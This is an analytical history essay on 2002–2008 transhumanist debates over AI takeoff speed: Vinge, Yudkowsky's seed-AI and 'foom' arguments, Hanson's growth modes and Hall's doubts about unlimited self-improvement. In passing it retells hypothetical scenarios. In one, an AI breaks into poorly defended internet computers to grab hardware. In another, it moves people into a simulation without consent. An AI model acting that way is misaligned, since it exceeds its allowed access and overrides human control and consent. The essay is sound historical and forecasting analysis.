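# How early Singularity forecasts about takeoff speed and self-improving AI have held up

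## The mailing lists, the terms they used and how their forecasts can be scored

From about 2002 to 2008, members of a few transhumanist mailing lists argued over what would happen once a computer program could improve its own design. Transhumanists want people to use technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind, and many on these lists thought AI would matter more than any other technology. They used "the Singularity" to mean the expected point at which minds more capable than present humans begin to drive events, after which prediction becomes much harder. They disagreed about most other things, and most sharply about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Some expected a takeoff of hours or days inside a single project, while others expected it to take years or decades and involve much of the economy.

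Evidence up to late 2026 supports different people on different points, and no camp on all of them. Some forecasts named a year that has since passed without the predicted event. The central claim in the dispute, that a self-improving AI would leave humanity behind within hours or weeks, can't be judged yet because AI has not reached the stage it describes.

### The lists and the people on them

The oldest of the lists was Extropians. Extropianism was a branch of transhumanism, set out by the philosopher Max More in a series of principles, that combined hope for indefinite lifespans with practical optimism and a strong taste for rational argument. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Luke Muehlhauser dates the list's launch to 1991 and says subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private, though a reader found some from 1996 and 1997 in the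 archive he had collected. According to a comment under *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list*, the archive of the list's successor, extropy-chat, starts about a year and a half after the older one stops. Because of these gaps, the absence of an argument from the archives is weak evidence that nobody made it.

Two other lists matter, SL4 and wta-talk. SL4 was an offshoot of Extropians, named after the fourth of the "shock levels" devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most active posters. Yudkowsky explained in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the levels measured what no longer shocked a person, so someone at level two could calmly think about exploring the galaxy. He admitted that most readers instead used the levels to measure what fascinated them. Wta-talk belonged to the World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce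 founded in 1998.

New lists formed partly because people were impatient with the old one. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians*, the charter for an earlier offshoot, praised the Extropians' intelligence and "continuous sheen of futurism", but reported a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on what to do now. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on what it called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals stay good for humans as it improves itself. The Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the original list, closed in 2006. Its president, Vita-More (2006), wrote in *Extropy Institute's Future* that the board considered its mission served.

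That same year, part of the argument moved from the lists to a conference, the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. The second summit was in San Francisco in September 2007. Bailey (2007) put the audience at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the magazine *Reason*.

The people whose positions come up most often are these:

- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, popularised the word "Singularity" in its present sense.
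- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, argued for a fast takeoff.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that smarter machines would make growth explode.
- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, extrapolated from trends in computing and expected people to merge with their machines.
- Ben Goertzel, of the company Novamente, wanted to raise learning programs in virtual worlds, much as parents raise children.
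- Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., expected AI sooner than almost anyone.

### From Good's argument to the 1998 discussion

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than any of the mailing lists. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published an article on what he called the ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage that later writers built on. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough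 to tell them how to control it. Muehlhauser traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959.

Good's argument gives a reason to think that each machine could design a better successor, but it doesn't specify how much better, or whether a round of redesign would take an afternoon or a decade. If each round yields less than the one before, progress could even level off. Nearly everything people later argued about on the lists concerned these open questions. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

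The central analogy in Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, gives a reason to expect rapid change. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can test the results. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and people. They would also use their greater intelligence to make still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

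This argument is only suggestive. It works for problems that thinking alone can solve, but a faster mind may spend most of its time waiting when a problem needs experiments, factories or other people's consent. Vinge conceded that he could offer only analogies for the aftermath. Besides AI, he listed three other routes to superhuman intelligence (computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain), so a failure of AI alone would not have refuted him. But he did say he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

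By 1998 the idea had a following, but Hanson thought it had received very little criticism. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

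Hanson wanted to pin down Vinge's claim so that people could test it. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced the claim to two statements: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither statement specified a pace. In his reply, one of fifteen posts he later put online from the debate by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson conceded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but that these were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them.

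*Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate until someone fleshed it out with "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". Yudkowsky was ready to provide one, and much of the next decade's argument was about his model rather than Vinge's. He also wrote a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, which is a fair description of the posts around it. In the parody, the Singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and a "cognitive engineer" (himself), and each recognises in it the subject he already loves.

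Vinge offered odds in that 1998 discussion, though he called it foolish to bet. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, he ranked a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" as most likely, meaning one that arises from great numbers of small networked processors. His second most likely outcome was that no Singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Gentler routes, in which people and machines grow more capable together, came after that. The fast takeoff he thought most likely therefore differs from one in which a lone program rewrites itself in a laboratory. A forecaster can be right about how fast a takeoff happens and wrong about how widely it is distributed, or the reverse.

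### Soft and hard takeoff

Vinge (2005) gave the clearest definitions seven years later, in slides for the Accelerating Change conference. He distinguished two cases by how long the transition through the Singularity would take. In a soft takeoff, "the complete transition takes years", perhaps with "the exact beginning and end points a matter of debate". In a hard takeoff, it takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors".

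He cited three works for a soft takeoff: Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1999) and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005). He cited one for a hard takeoff, Greg Bear's short story "Blood Music" (1983), and noted that there were reasons to find a hard takeoff plausible, even likely. These citations show what each side had published, not how well it had argued. The works were also not all independent of the mailing lists, since a co-founder of the Extropy Institute recalls in the Roots of Progress newsletter that Stross credited the ideas in *Accelerando* to years of reading the Extropians list.

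Vinge saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it might well be impossible to plan for rationally. He called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", but still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic future.

His two cases leave a wide range of takeoff durations unclassified. A three-month takeoff is too slow to be hard on a strict reading of the 100 hours and too fast to be soft. People on the lists commonly used "hard takeoff" more loosely, for anything lasting from hours to weeks, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Some forecasts span the whole gap. In September 1998, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky estimated that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year after the first AI with superhuman scientific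 ability. A fifty-week takeoff would fit that forecast, but most people would not call it hard.

### How to score a forecast of this kind

Vinge's definitions also show why the forecasts are hard to score. Under them, the start and end of a soft takeoff are open to debate, so a believer can claim in almost any year that one is under way. A hard takeoff has no obvious precursors, so decades without signs of one do not count against the forecast. Both features follow from what the scenarios describe, but they make each scenario harder to disprove.

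No event could show some other versions of the idea to be false. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argues that the Singularity has in a sense already happened, because firms and markets design things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. Mike Lorrey argues in the same exchange that it will never happen, because it recedes like a horizon as people grow more capable. Vinge objected to the horizon comparison with a claim that could turn out to be false, that the coming change was very likely as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

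Conditional forecasts have to be scored differently. Most claims about a hard takeoff take the form "once an AI can do X, Y will follow within days", and if no AI can yet do X, the absence of Y is no evidence against them. Yudkowsky's 1998 estimate contains two such conditionals. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and his estimate of an hour to a year would run only from that point. He never got a project on that scale. Because people who hold such claims can keep making X more demanding, the forecast has to be scored against the condition they stated at the time. Trends that fall short of X may count for or against the forecast, but they do not settle it.

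It is also hard to establish what people actually predicted. In April 2002 a member of the Extropians list described the hardest takeoff he knew of, which he attributed to "Eliezer et al". In this scenario, an AI writes all its own software in the last minutes before the Singularity, then moves every thinking being into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. Yudkowsky (2002), in *singularity logic loop*, replied that a superintelligence could do this, but that he knew of only one person who had proposed moving people without their consent, that this person might since have reconsidered, and that he himself thought it violated Friendliness. Since this account was disputed while both men were on the same list and the scenario was still being discussed, a retelling twenty years later deserves even less trust. Sources also disagree about dates. According to Bailey, Yudkowsky told the 2007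 Summit that Vinge first proposed the Singularity in the 1970s, whereas Hanson dates Vinge's first talks on it to the 1980s.

Forecasts also underestimate progress as well as overestimate it. Bailey reports that Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, made this point at the same Summit. Norvig's example was a 1986 novel by Arthur C. Clarke, set 1,500 years in the future, in which humanity can store only a few billion pages and one user at a time waits tens of seconds for an answer. Google had far surpassed that within about twenty years. A fair count of the extropians' errors has to include advances that proved easier or came sooner than they expected.

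The forecasts at issue date from about 2002 to 2008. Several of the people involved were writing well before then and went on long after, and some changed their minds, so anything they said outside those years needs its own date and cannot stand in for what they thought in, say, 2005. Four verdicts are enough to sort the claims:

- *Borne out*: any condition in the claim has come about, and events match it in substance, including the timing if it gave one.
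- *Partly borne out*: events match one separable part of the claim and contradict another, or they went in the predicted direction at a clearly different size or speed.
- *Not borne out*: the deadline has passed, or the condition has come about, and the predicted thing did not follow.
- *Not yet tested*: the condition has not come about, or the deadline still lies ahead.

A claim too vague to fail gets none of these verdicts, though its author may also have made a more specific claim that does. Voss's forecast is specific enough to score easily. According to Bailey, he told the 2007 Summit that AIs of the kind under discussion would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five". None had arrived by September 2017, so the verdict is "not borne out". The verdict on Vinge's hard takeoff of under 100 hours is "not yet tested".

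## The case that a self-improving program would take off in days or hours

Yudkowsky made the most detailed case for a hard takeoff, in several versions over about ten years. He argued that humans have improved their tools, methods and knowledge, and that some of these improvements, such as writing and science, make further discoveries easier. But nobody has rewritten the human brain, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI is a program, so it could in principle rewrite the part of itself that thinks, and the new version could be better at the next rewrite. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to die out or to carry the AI far past human ability within weeks or hours.

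Yudkowsky called the starting point a "seed AI", a program built to understand and rewrite itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the ambition to build self-improving software back to the beginnings of computer science. Yudkowsky's more contentious claim was that a seed AI's growth would be abrupt.

### Bottlenecks and snaps

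An early version dates from the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas. Max More was sure that AI would reach human level but doubted that it would then immediately become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this the best objection anyone had raised and answered it with a model of three quantities. Power is the raw computing available to the AI, efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence is the result. Intelligence feeds back into efficiency because a more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code.

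He expected a seed AI to get stuck at a bottleneck, most likely because it did not yet understand its own architecture, and then to "snap" upwards. The snap would begin below human level, quickly pass it, and end only when the AI was intelligent enough to build advanced manufacturing for itself.

In Yudkowsky's model, the less efficient the programmers' code is, the larger the sudden jump in intelligence when the AI improves it. Suppose a crude seed AI needs a hundred times the power of a human brain. If it then makes its code as efficient as the brain's, its old level of thought takes up 1% of the machine, and the other 99% is free for more thinking. Now suppose the code is so good that the AI matches a human on a tenth of a brain's power. It has no wasted power to recover and may be unable to improve on its creators' efficiency, so it could stay at human level for years. Yudkowsky thought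 this could last through two or three doublings of computing power, with ten years as the upper limit. Later summaries of his position tend to leave out this possible pause.

Hanson asked what supported these conclusions, if not analogy with earlier growth in intelligence. He pointed out that smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but that they also try the easy, valuable improvements first, which offsets this advantage. Yudkowsky (1998) replied the next day that analogies were inappropriate here because nothing in nature redesigns itself. Human brains do not reshape the evolution that produced them, whereas in a seed AI the designer and the thing designed are the same. Each gain in intelligence therefore either makes the AI efficient enough to keep improving itself or fails to, and the result is "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Slow improvement would occur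 only when people intervened or added computing power.

That either-or is close to true by definition, but it doesn't determine how long each step takes, because a reaction can sustain itself slowly. Yudkowsky did not claim certainty, and said he was guessing where the bottlenecks would be.

### Flatline or foom

He gave a fuller version in two blog posts of December 2008, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff". They were part of a long exchange with Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Recursive Self-Improvement" divides the history of problem-solving on Earth into five levels:

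- *Metacognitive*: natural selection, which built brains and worked at a roughly constant strength.
- *Cognitive*: the human brain, the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, and roughly constant for the last ten thousand.
- *Metaknowledge*: methods for finding things out, such as science and professional specialisation.
- *Knowledge*: the science and engineering that people have accumulated.
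- *Object level*: what people make and do with all of this.

In Yudkowsky's account, constant selection on brains produced linear or slightly accelerating progress. Brains that stayed the same then produced exponential or slightly faster progress by working on knowledge, because knowledge helps people find more knowledge. He argued that a self-improving AI would also use what it made to improve its own thinking.

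Yudkowsky used a bond to illustrate how a feedback loop changes growth. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total interest received grows linearly, *y = m·t*. If the owner uses it to buy more bonds, growth depends on how much has already built up, *dy/dt = m·y*, so the total grows exponentially, *y = e^(m·t)*. Over thirty years, a $100 bond paying 10% a year earns $300 in interest if the owner spends it and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it. Yudkowsky used the equations to show why a trend from before a feedback loop existed is a poor guide to what happens afterward, but he did not think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI.

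A feedback loop doesn't guarantee growth, and he gave two examples of loops that stop. An optimising compiler, which turns source code into faster machine code, can speed itself up by processing its own code, but only once, by perhaps 50%. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could modify its own rules of thumb, including the ones it used for making modifications. It improved some of them, and the improved rules made a few more improvements before progress stopped.

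Yudkowsky saw only an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole" between an AI's self-improvement stopping and exploding. For an AI to improve at a pace that people would find gradual, the returns on its self-improvement would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. He thought the evidence from evolution made this even less likely. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet this modest increase was enough to separate people from chimpanzees. Natural selection works without insight, and still progress toward human intelligence did not visibly slow.

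Mathematically, the range of conditions that produce growth between a flat line and an explosion is wider than this argument claims. The bond equation gives steady exponential growth for every positive value of *m*, with a doubling time of about seven years at 10% and about seventy at 1%. Growth can also continue despite diminishing returns. If the rate of improvement rises only with the square root of what the AI has achieved so far, its ability grows roughly as the square of time.

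When a reader pressed Yudkowsky on this kind of objection, he said his claim was only that an AI would "not hit the human timescale keyhole". He reasoned that its speed of improvement could fall anywhere in an enormous range, most of which people would experience as either stuck or instantaneous. This is a better argument, but it treats the AI's speed as if it were drawn at random. People build the AI and at first do all the work of improving it, so it starts out on the human timescale. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason why it would leave that timescale abruptly.

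The evidence from evolution comes from one lineage and stops at the human level. Yudkowsky conceded what he considered a small "loophole", that intelligent designers might get diminishing returns even though natural selection had gotten accelerating ones. But this is much the same as Hanson's point that easy improvements come first, and it will be familiar to anyone who has worked on a mature technology.

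### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter he had drafted by August 2006. It begins with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". At the time, splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks. Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was stacking layers of uranium and graphite to build the first nuclear reactor. Fermi had calculated that it would begin to sustain a chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers.

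Whether the chain reaction died out or grew depended on the multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If *k* is 0.9994, 1,000 neutrons have 999.4 successors in the next generation, about 500 after 1,155 generations and eventually none. Raising *k* by little more than a tenth of 1%, to 1.0006, gives them 1,000.6 successors in the next generation and about 2,000 after 1,155, and the number keeps growing until something in the pile changes.

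Fermi's pile ran at the higher figure. Trapnell (1946), who wrote the first full account of the experiment after consulting scientists who took part, puts the final withdrawal of a control rod at 3.25 p.m. on 2 December 1942. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes and rose about 16,000-fold (fourteen doublings give 16,384). At that value of *k*, a two-minute doubling time implies that each generation took about a tenth of a second. That is slow for a nuclear reaction, because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge late. Had Fermi raised *k* to about 1.0065, the reaction would have sustained itself without the late neutrons and grown too fast for anyone to stop.

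Yudkowsky concluded from this that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence once it passed a similar threshold. The pile does show that such thresholds exist, and that a long run of disappointing results below one is no evidence of safety above it. It also shows that the pace of research into a process can be a very bad guide to the pace of the process itself.

Applying this analogy to AI requires several assumptions, one of which is that *k* stays constant. The pile's *k* barely changed over the 28 minutes because the pile used up almost none of its uranium. An AI that has made the best improvements to its code has fewer good ones left, as the compiler example shows, so its *k* may fall below 1 as it improves. Its *k* could also rise if each improvement opened up several more, and the analogy gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

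The argument also assumes that each generation, or cycle of AI improvement, is short. With monthly cycles, a *k* of 1.0006 would double the AI's ability in about 96 years, and a *k* of 1.5 would double it in under two months. With hourly cycles, a *k* of 1.5 would double it in under two hours. So a takeoff in hours requires very short cycles as well as a *k* above 1. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2008 that human knowledge has long fed on itself with *k* greater than 1, and that growth has been gradual enough for people to live through.

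Anyone with a neutron counter could also have watched the pile approach criticality. Below the threshold, each neutron supplied from outside leads on average to 1/(1−*k*) neutrons in total, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and nearly 1,700 when it is 0.9994. Such clear warning fits badly with Vinge's picture of a hard takeoff without obvious precursors, although a warning is useful only to someone who can interpret it. The 2025 supplement makes this point against present-day developers, arguing that they understand AI far less well than Fermi understood uranium.

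### Idle hardware and faster thought

Recursion was the largest part of the case, but "Hard Takeoff" adds sources of sudden growth that don't depend on it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a great many. He writes that an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas evolution took around five million years to enlarge the hominid brain fivefold.

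Yudkowsky allowed that a 10,000-fold increase in computing might speed up the AI's improvement only tenfold. That would cut the fifty years to five, which is still too slow for a hard takeoff. The remaining speedup would have to come from recursion. Each later improvement would run on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it would be more likely to lead to others, and the extra machines could push the AI past its threshold, as extra uranium can make a nuclear pile go critical.

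Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of a single train of thought. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 took two billion steps a second, or 20 million times as many. An AI couldn't use all of that advantage, because one processor step does far less than a moment's activity across billions of neurons. If it could, it would do a year's thinking in under two seconds. He claimed only that a well-designed, midsize cluster of computers could probably think much faster than a person.

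Both jumps require plentiful hardware when the right program arrives. In 2008 Yudkowsky believed hardware was plentiful because computing had advanced much further than AI theory. He guessed that a desktop computer might be enough for a human-level mind. If so, the surplus would have been enormous, but his guess is disputed, like most such guesses. If AI works only once researchers have barely enough computing power to run it, little is left over for a sudden jump.

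Another jump would come from insight. He expected the takeoff itself, "the real FOOM", when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code. He thought this would happen around the time an AI could handle the range of things humans handle, though a cascade of improvements might begin earlier.

### The narrow range of human ability

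Yudkowsky also thought people would misjudge how close such an AI was, because they overestimate the differences in intelligence between humans. He thought that when people hear "intelligence", they think of Einstein and measure everyone else against him. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the whole range from "village idiot" to Einstein "fits into a small dot" on the range from amoeba to human. He compared differences in IQ to differences of a few millimetres among giants.

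His reason comes from genetics. If an organ needs ten parts, each depending on a different gene, and half the population carries each gene, only one individual in 1,024 will have the complete organ. That is too rare for natural selection to favor those genes much. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has nearly all of it. The brain is complex machinery, so Einstein's had the same basic design as everyone else's, with minor variations.

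If Yudkowsky was right, an AI could appear to leap past humanity even if its progress never sped up. He gave no figure for the human range, but say it covers 1% of the distance from the simplest mind to the cleverest person. An AI that took fifty years to reach the bottom of that range would then cross it in about six months at the same speed. After decades of machines stupider than anyone they knew, observers would see one become cleverer than everyone they knew within a year.

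The genetic argument shows that human brains are alike in design, but not that they are alike in ability. Yudkowsky's own case for a takeoff relies on small differences in design having enormous effects. He wrote that people build "toys that are a thousand times as neat" as a chimpanzee's, with a brain only a few times larger. If a modest difference between species can have that much effect, smaller differences within a species might also matter a good deal. It is also doubtful that a single scale can rank every mind. An AI may pass the best humans at one task years before it matches a child at another, in which case there is no single date on which it crosses the human range.

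### What would count as foom

Yudkowsky stated the forecast most precisely near the end of the 2008 debate. He expected an AI's capability to increase fast, in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and locally, inside one project rather than across the economy. "Foom" meant that the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce advances that would take humans decades.

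Yudkowsky's timescale varied. His 1998 estimate was an hour to a year. In the 2002 exchange about the hardest takeoff, he did not comment on the other man's figure of a few minutes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a much later retelling in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, puts his takeoff at anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. For the 2008 version, the natural starting point is the one he named, when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do.

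In 2008, a reader asked Yudkowsky what he would say if someone built an AI without Friendliness, it did no great harm, and Hanson turned out to be right about growth. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't call Hanson lucky, because his own model made that outcome so improbable that, if it happened, "it simply means I'm stupid".

Several parts of the case can be checked before any takeoff:

- AI systems that improve themselves without help do so in snaps and bottlenecks, and slow, steady gains come only from human work or added computing.
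- Efforts to design better AI meet no sharply diminishing returns below human level.
- Hardware is plentiful when researchers find the right methods, so ability jumps once they do.
- AI systems cross the range from weak to outstanding human performance quickly.
- The ability to do AI theory arrives at about the same time as human breadth in other fields.

Other claims concern what happens after an AI meets Yudkowsky's condition, and only a takeoff, or its failure to happen, can test them:

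- The AI goes from doing AI theory to far-superhuman ability in weeks or hours.
- Returns on redesign stay high well beyond the human level.
- The whole increase takes place inside one project, before others can catch up.
- If an AI does stall at human level, it breaks through within ten years.

An AI that reached human level and was still at that level eleven years later would refute the last of these, the 1998 limit.

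## The case that growth would be shared and humans would stay in the loop

Yudkowsky defined foom as both fast and local. Three people who took AI seriously doubted that a single program could outgrow the world by improving itself. Hanson thought the rest of the economy would share in the growth. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on machine ethics in the same period, thought unlimited self-improvement needed a community of researchers. Russell Wallace, a poster on extropy-chat, expected AI to remain a collection of tools, with people supplying the work.

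### Growth in the largest system that can share

In June 2006 Yudkowsky posted a draft of his chapter on AI risk to extropy-chat. Hanson (2006) replied in *Two draft papers* that he got stuck on the idea that a fairly isolated AI could go suddenly from negligible to overwhelming power. The draft's main argument was that an AI could rewrite its own code, but Hanson thought this established only a logical possibility. He argued that an AI's code is one part of the larger system that improves it, just as genes are one part of natural selection and beliefs are one part of human progress. Some parts of any such system are easier to change than others, and he wanted a reason to think AI was different.

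He proposed a general rule that when knowledge builds up in many small, compatible pieces, growth happens in the largest system that can share them. Animals share genes mainly within a species, so the improvements that arise in one family are small compared with those it gains from the rest of the species through sex. People share knowledge by talking, copying and trading, so a small group gains far more from everyone else's inventions than from its own. An AI that could share its improvements, or sell what it made with them, would be one more member of this larger system.

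Hanson argued that an isolated AI could leave everyone behind only if it had a far more effective way of producing knowledge and also found sharing knowledge internally vastly easier than sharing it with outsiders. People already have some of the second advantage, because moving an idea around one's own head is much easier and more reliable than explaining it to someone else. Yet most innovation still comes from ideas that people share, because one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy. The AI's advantage in internal sharing therefore "would have to be enormous".

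Suppose a project does a thousandth of the world's AI research. If it exchanges no ideas with anyone, it must be about a thousand times as productive as its rivals just to keep pace with them collectively. Hanson's argument is strong against a project this isolated. It is weaker against the more usual kind of secretive project, which publishes nothing but can read everything its rivals publish, and so needs only a modest edge to stay ahead.

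In his 2008 exchange of posts with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that information leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products all limit how far the winner of a technological race can pull ahead. He thought leaks had become much more common over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival on Earth, but the first groups to farm and industrialize gained much smaller advantages over others.

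Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group could improve its way to dominance, this one had an excellent start. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky blamed a weak feedback loop, in which too little of what the team made improved the team itself. Both explanations fit this case, where people still did the thinking with help from the tools, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

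### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson did not expect growth to stay slow. In June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, told the Extropians list that the world economy, then doubling every 15 years, might within about 50 years switch to doubling in anything from one month to four years. He had been treating history as a series of "modes", each with its own steady exponential growth rate. A later revision of the underlying paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), gives these figures for the model he preferred:

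| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | about 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because the economy was doubling about every 15 years. Hanson's model treats the move from farming to industry as very gradual, with the full industrial rate still to come. Each growth mode in the table is roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. When he applied the same jumps to industry, he got a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

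These numbers are very precise for estimates based on three jumps. A simpler model in the same paper, which adds the modes together, gives anything from 18 days to four years. The dates are even less certain. If industry lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming had, the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996, and Hanson got 2072 only by using the growth of brains as his guide. He also tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and projecting forward. The world economy grew 37-fold over the next century, while the simpler model projected 35-fold growth and the one he preferred projected 22-fold.

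The preferred model also has industry overtaking farming in 2020. At that point, the growth rate should be the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year, and rising. World growth in the decade before was nearer 3% or 4%, so this part of the model has not held up, though that is weak evidence about whether a new mode will come.

In an essay that Finney (2004) reposted to extropy-chat in *Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained what could cause a jump in economic growth. About 70% of world income pays for human labour, and the supply of people grows slowly. Once machines can do almost everything people do, factories can produce workers as fast as the economy needs them. Hanson thought AI software might take centuries to develop at its current pace, so he expected these workers to be emulations, which are human brains scanned and run as software. In his illustration, world growth is 6% in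 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. That is far too gradual for a hard takeoff, but living through it would be alarming. People who owned shares in the firms making the machines would get very rich, while people with only their wages could starve.

Finney noticed a tension with another of Hanson's essays, which concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. Both essays could be right if computers mostly helped workers, so the number of workers still limited growth, whereas emulations would replace workers. But then the forecast depends on machines replacing nearly all human labour, because any essential job that only people can do would limit growth.

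Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that all economic growth so far had depended on human brains running at a constant speed. He illustrated this with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, and assumed that each doubling took engineers 18 months of work. If the engineers were software running on the latest chips, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The second doubling would then take nine months and the third four and a half, and the whole infinite series would finish in three years. Infinite computing is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky didn't consider the example realistic, but he thought it showed why the doubling time would not stay constant.

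Hanson replied that anyone can get an explosion on paper by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of factors change together, including several such loops, and the result is usually exponential growth. He put the chance that the pattern of growth modes would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. But as Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelming, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. Both expected growth to become extremely fast, so they mainly disagreed about where it would happen.

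### Hall's community of scientists

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reported that many researchers thought a machine able to improve itself without limit was an illusion, and called the belief in one the "bootstrap fallacy". Their evidence was half a century of AI research, in which programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area fixed in advance, and more general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. Lenat's EURISKO and its predecessor AM came closest to success, but both stopped making progress.

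Hall accepted this record but doubted that it covered every possible machine. He asked whether programs above some threshold, which he called universality, can keep improving themselves forever. A human-level AI that can build another human-level AI has not necessarily crossed that threshold, because each AI might build the next without any of them getting better.

Speed is not enough either. Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. This assumes that speed doubles every year; if it doubled every 18 months, the gain would be about a hundredfold. Such an AI would be formidable, but it might reach the same limits as a person, but sooner.

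The evidence on whether AI could keep improving itself was mixed. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. Any learner also needs built-in assumptions about what to expect, and the assumptions that make it quick at some things make it bad at others. But evolution also has to search an ever larger space, and by the pessimists' reasoning it should have stalled at single cells.

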